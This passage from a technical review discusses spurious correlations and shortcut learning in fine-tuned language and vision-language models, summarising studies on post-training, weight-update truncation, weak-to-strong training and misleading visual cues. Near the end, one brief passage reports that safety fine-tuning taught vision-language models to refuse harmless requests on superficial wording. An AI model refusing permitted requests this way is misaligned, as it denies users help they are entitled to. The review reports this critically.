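In this example the output shrinks but never gets the wrong sign, whereas a spurious feature can cause confident mistakes. The theorem concerns the hinge loss, which is 0.8 at b = −0.8 even though the classification is correct. A constant loss on the new distribution therefore does not by itself imply low accuracy.

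The evidence from deep networks is indirect. After training, neurons in the CLIP students responded strongly to only a few classes, and this selectivity dropped on new distributions. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added red borders to randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, regardless of label, visualisations of a ResNet's features changed colour noticeably. Both findings are consistent with contamination, but neither measures how much it lowers accuracy.

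Contamination and spurious correlation also involve different kinds of change between training and test data. In Waterbirds, the test images combine the birds with the same kinds of background in new ways, so the backgrounds stay within their training range. Contamination is a more plausible cause of failure when a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches. It could then limit last-layer retraining, because a new last layer cannot recover information from neurons that have switched off.

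Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear classifier fitted with labels from the target domain usually worked well on features that ERM had learned from other domains. This may be because their networks were pretrained. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that after diverse pretraining, a network still has background features but represents them more linearly, so they interfere less with the core features. They offer preliminary evidence but no proof.

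## Fine-tuned language and vision-language models

Most of the results so far come from small networks and image classifiers. A large pretrained model often represents the core feature before fine-tuning starts, so slow learning of that feature should matter less. But the model may also have learned spurious correlations in pretraining, where nobody knows the agreement rate p.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) treat these two sources of correlation separately. A language model asked a logic question about smoking and lung cancer may answer based on how often the two appear together in its training text. Gui and Ji replace such events with randomly assigned letters, so the wording carries no information about the answer. On two reasoning benchmarks, models with about 3 billion parameters fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples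 outperformed both conventionally fine-tuned models and larger ones.

Models can rely strongly on such cues even without further fine-tuning. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) changed one gender word in each prompt for diagnoses to which gender is irrelevant. This changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

### Counterexamples in the fine-tuning data

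*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that models such as BERT got their robustness from a small number of minority examples. When these were scarce, pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch. This fits the earlier results at high p. A pretrained model may have the right features, but only minority examples show that the spurious one is unreliable.

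Later work found the same weakness in larger models. In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment", meaning the second sentence follows from the first. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and two other datasets with natural cues. BERT averaged 87.8% on data like the training data but only 50.7% out of distribution. On five harder tests, a larger BERT averaged 61.7% and T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, averaged 70.8%. Mixing the representations of minority examples into those of majority examples during training raised T5-3B's average to 77.3%, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the model less accurate than it could be.

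### Correlation strength in post-training

Post-training is further training that makes a pretrained language model follow instructions. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three post-training methods on instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better response in a pair, and KTO trains it on responses marked as good or bad.

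They planted a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training pairs, then tested the models on broader data. The figures below are the average accuracies of the three models, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Documents: good answers contain certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
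| Documents: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Documents: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Documents: the good answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Maths: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |

The planted words and dates, which most resemble the spurious features in earlier sections, changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The largest drop came from teaching models to reply "no answer", which changes the task. Three other instruction-following experiments gave either small, mixed changes or accuracy too low to be informative.

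These percentages are not agreement rates. If the cue is equally likely to appear in either response in the remaining pairs, 10% and 90% correspond to p = 0.55 and p = 0.95. If the cue never appears in the remaining pairs, neither condition contains any counterexamples. For SFT, p is undefined because the model trains only on good responses.

The test also measures correctness rather than reliance on the cue, so a model that adds an unnecessary date to a correct answer can still score full marks. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, while SFT does better on questions about documents. But SFT ran for three epochs, compared with one for DPO and KTO, and used a step size four to seven times as large. The smaller changes under DPO and KTO may therefore partly reflect less training.

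### Where shortcuts sit in the weight changes

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, looked for shortcuts in the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Sun and Troitskii used the same singular value decomposition as Yunis, with the strongest directions first. They kept only the first k terms of each matrix, added them to the original weights and tested the model without further training.

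Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion. They used four datasets, which were CivilComments, MNLI, QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim). The cues were mentions of identity groups in CivilComments and word overlap in the others. They used the correlations already present in the datasets and did not vary p.

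For all 12 combinations of model and dataset, keeping between 5% and 20% of the directions reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Sun and Troitskii claim in their abstract that the gap shrank by up to fivefold on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. The truncation requires no group labels, but they used such labels to measure the gap when choosing what share of the directions to keep.

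Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning puts the main task in the strongest directions of the weight update and the shortcut in the weaker ones. Keeping the weakest directions or a random selection worked less well than keeping the strongest, so it matters which directions are kept. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update to a few directions from the start, did not reproduce the benefit. But truncation also moves the model back towards its original weights, which may have been less biased, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects on most of the datasets. Shrinking the whole update uniformly would be a useful comparison.

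The proposal seems to conflict with the results of Yunis and of Lim and colleagues, in which shortcuts occupied the strongest directions. The strength of the correlation may explain the difference. In MNIST-CIFAR the digit predicts every label, whereas the agreement rate in CivilComments is only 62%.

In a second experiment, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training set and to no positive ones, so the cue predicted the label perfectly (p = 1). On test reviews where the marker was unrelated to sentiment, the original model was about 88% accurate and the fine-tuned model 51%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 83 points higher when the marker agreed with the label than when it did not, which implies accuracies of about 93% and 10%.

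Fine-tuning therefore made the model follow the marker even though it could already recognise sentiment. The text of each review still indicated its sentiment, although Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only signal available to learn. A simpler explanation, based on the log-odds rule, is that the marker was right on every training example, while the model's own reading was right only about 88% of the time. Keeping the strongest 20% of the directions reduced the gap by only about 24% in the smaller Qwen model, so this shortcut was not confined to the weak directions.

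### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Fine-tuning labels can come from a model that relies on a spurious feature. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker "teacher" model learns from labelled data and then labels new examples for a stronger "student". *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines when the student outperforms its teacher if both datasets contain few minority examples.

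Their theory treats each stage as a linear regression on frozen pretrained features. Both models represent the core feature, but they represent the background differently, and the teacher mixes it more heavily with the core feature. Let p_T be the agreement rate in the teacher's labelled data, p_S the rate in the student's unlabelled data and p_test the rate at test time. If the two models' background features are unrelated and the student has plenty of data, the errors are approximately

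teacher: C · [k + D · (p_T − p_test)²]

student: C · [1 + D · (p_T − p_S)²]

The factor C grows with label noise and shrinks as the teacher gets more labelled data. D measures how far apart the majority and minority groups are. k is at least 2 and grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the background.

The student's formula does not contain p_test. The student cannot copy how the teacher's errors depend on the background, because the student's background features are unrelated to the teacher's. It instead learns the teacher's average behaviour on the unlabelled data. This average is most accurate when the unlabelled data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data, just as a fitted line is most accurate near the middle of its data.

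For example, when k = 3 and D = 20, the two models have the following errors on balanced data, in multiples of C.

| p_T | p_S | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 7.05 | 5.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 5.05 |

The student improves on its teacher in the first three rows but not in the last. Balancing the unlabelled data makes the student of a biased teacher worse (first two rows). Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the student improves on its teacher whenever p_T = p_S, even when the models' background features partly overlap. If p_T and p_S differ, the student may not improve, however much unlabelled data it has.

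The theory covers errors caused by noisy labels and limited data. With unlimited labelled data, C falls to zero and both models ignore the background, as in the earlier results on unregularised least squares. The theory therefore doesn't cover the reliance on the background that logistic loss or regularisation can produce, which persists even with unlimited data.

Liu and colleagues experimented on image models, not language models. They froze five pretrained networks, paired them as teachers and students, and trained only a new classifier on each. They used four datasets. The original agreement rate was 0.95 for Waterbirds and for a set of cats and dogs on indoor or outdoor backgrounds, 0.995 for a set of faces (with age as the label and gender as the cue), and 1 for a set of objects on typical backgrounds.

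When the teacher's data were balanced, the student's average gain increased as its data became more balanced. When the teacher's data had the original correlation, the student gained when its data had the same p, but gained less as p_S fell towards 0.5. Both trends match the theory.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no group labels. They retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher's labels less heavily. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. If the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data are balanced, selecting confident examples removes a larger share of the minority group and so makes the student's data more like the teacher's.

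### Vision-language models and unfamiliar cues

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, may say that it is raining because someone has an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can learn to resist misleading cues that they did not encounter in fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue could explain. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept a cue only if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without it, which left 124 cues.

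The evaluation covered 15 models from 2025 or earlier. The best model scored 37.9% on the original misleading images, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because the questions selected were ones that GPT-4o had got wrong. On the generated images with the cue, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the cues and tested them on others.

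| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

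A separate experiment raised the share of misleading examples from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps. Accuracy on new cues rose and accuracy on ordinary questions fell. This resembles lowering p, but the actual p is unknown because nobody labelled the cues in the ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that their usual performance depends partly on shortcuts. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In the generated images the cue always suggests a wrong answer, so a model could learn to reject the answer suggested by the most prominent cue. That would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where such cues are often right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the cue would help distinguish these explanations.

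Without fine-tuning, a prompt telling the models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised accuracy on the original misleading images from 38% to 52% for Qwen and from 16% to 42% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about 2 points or less. Since a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, the models may already have represented some of the information they were failing to use. But accuracy could also have risen if the models simply abandoned their first answers.

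Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut while appearing to teach the intended behaviour. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that safety fine-tuning taught vision-language models to refuse requests based on superficial features of their wording, so the models also refused harmless ones.

### Learning speed

None of the results here measures how quickly a fine-tuned language or vision-language model learns core and spurious features at different values of p. Shuieh and colleagues, for example, compare final accuracy. Korakakis and colleagues report that their method balances the training dynamics of minority and majority examples, but they use natural correlations, which do not isolate the effect of p.

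The theory for small networks suggests that a stronger correlation should slow learning less in pretrained models than in models trained from scratch, because the slowdown eases as the core feature contributes more to the output. A model that can already recognise sentiment starts fine-tuning with much of that contribution in place. To test this prediction, researchers would have to track a model's response to each feature throughout fine-tuning at several values of p, as Qiu and colleagues did for small networks.
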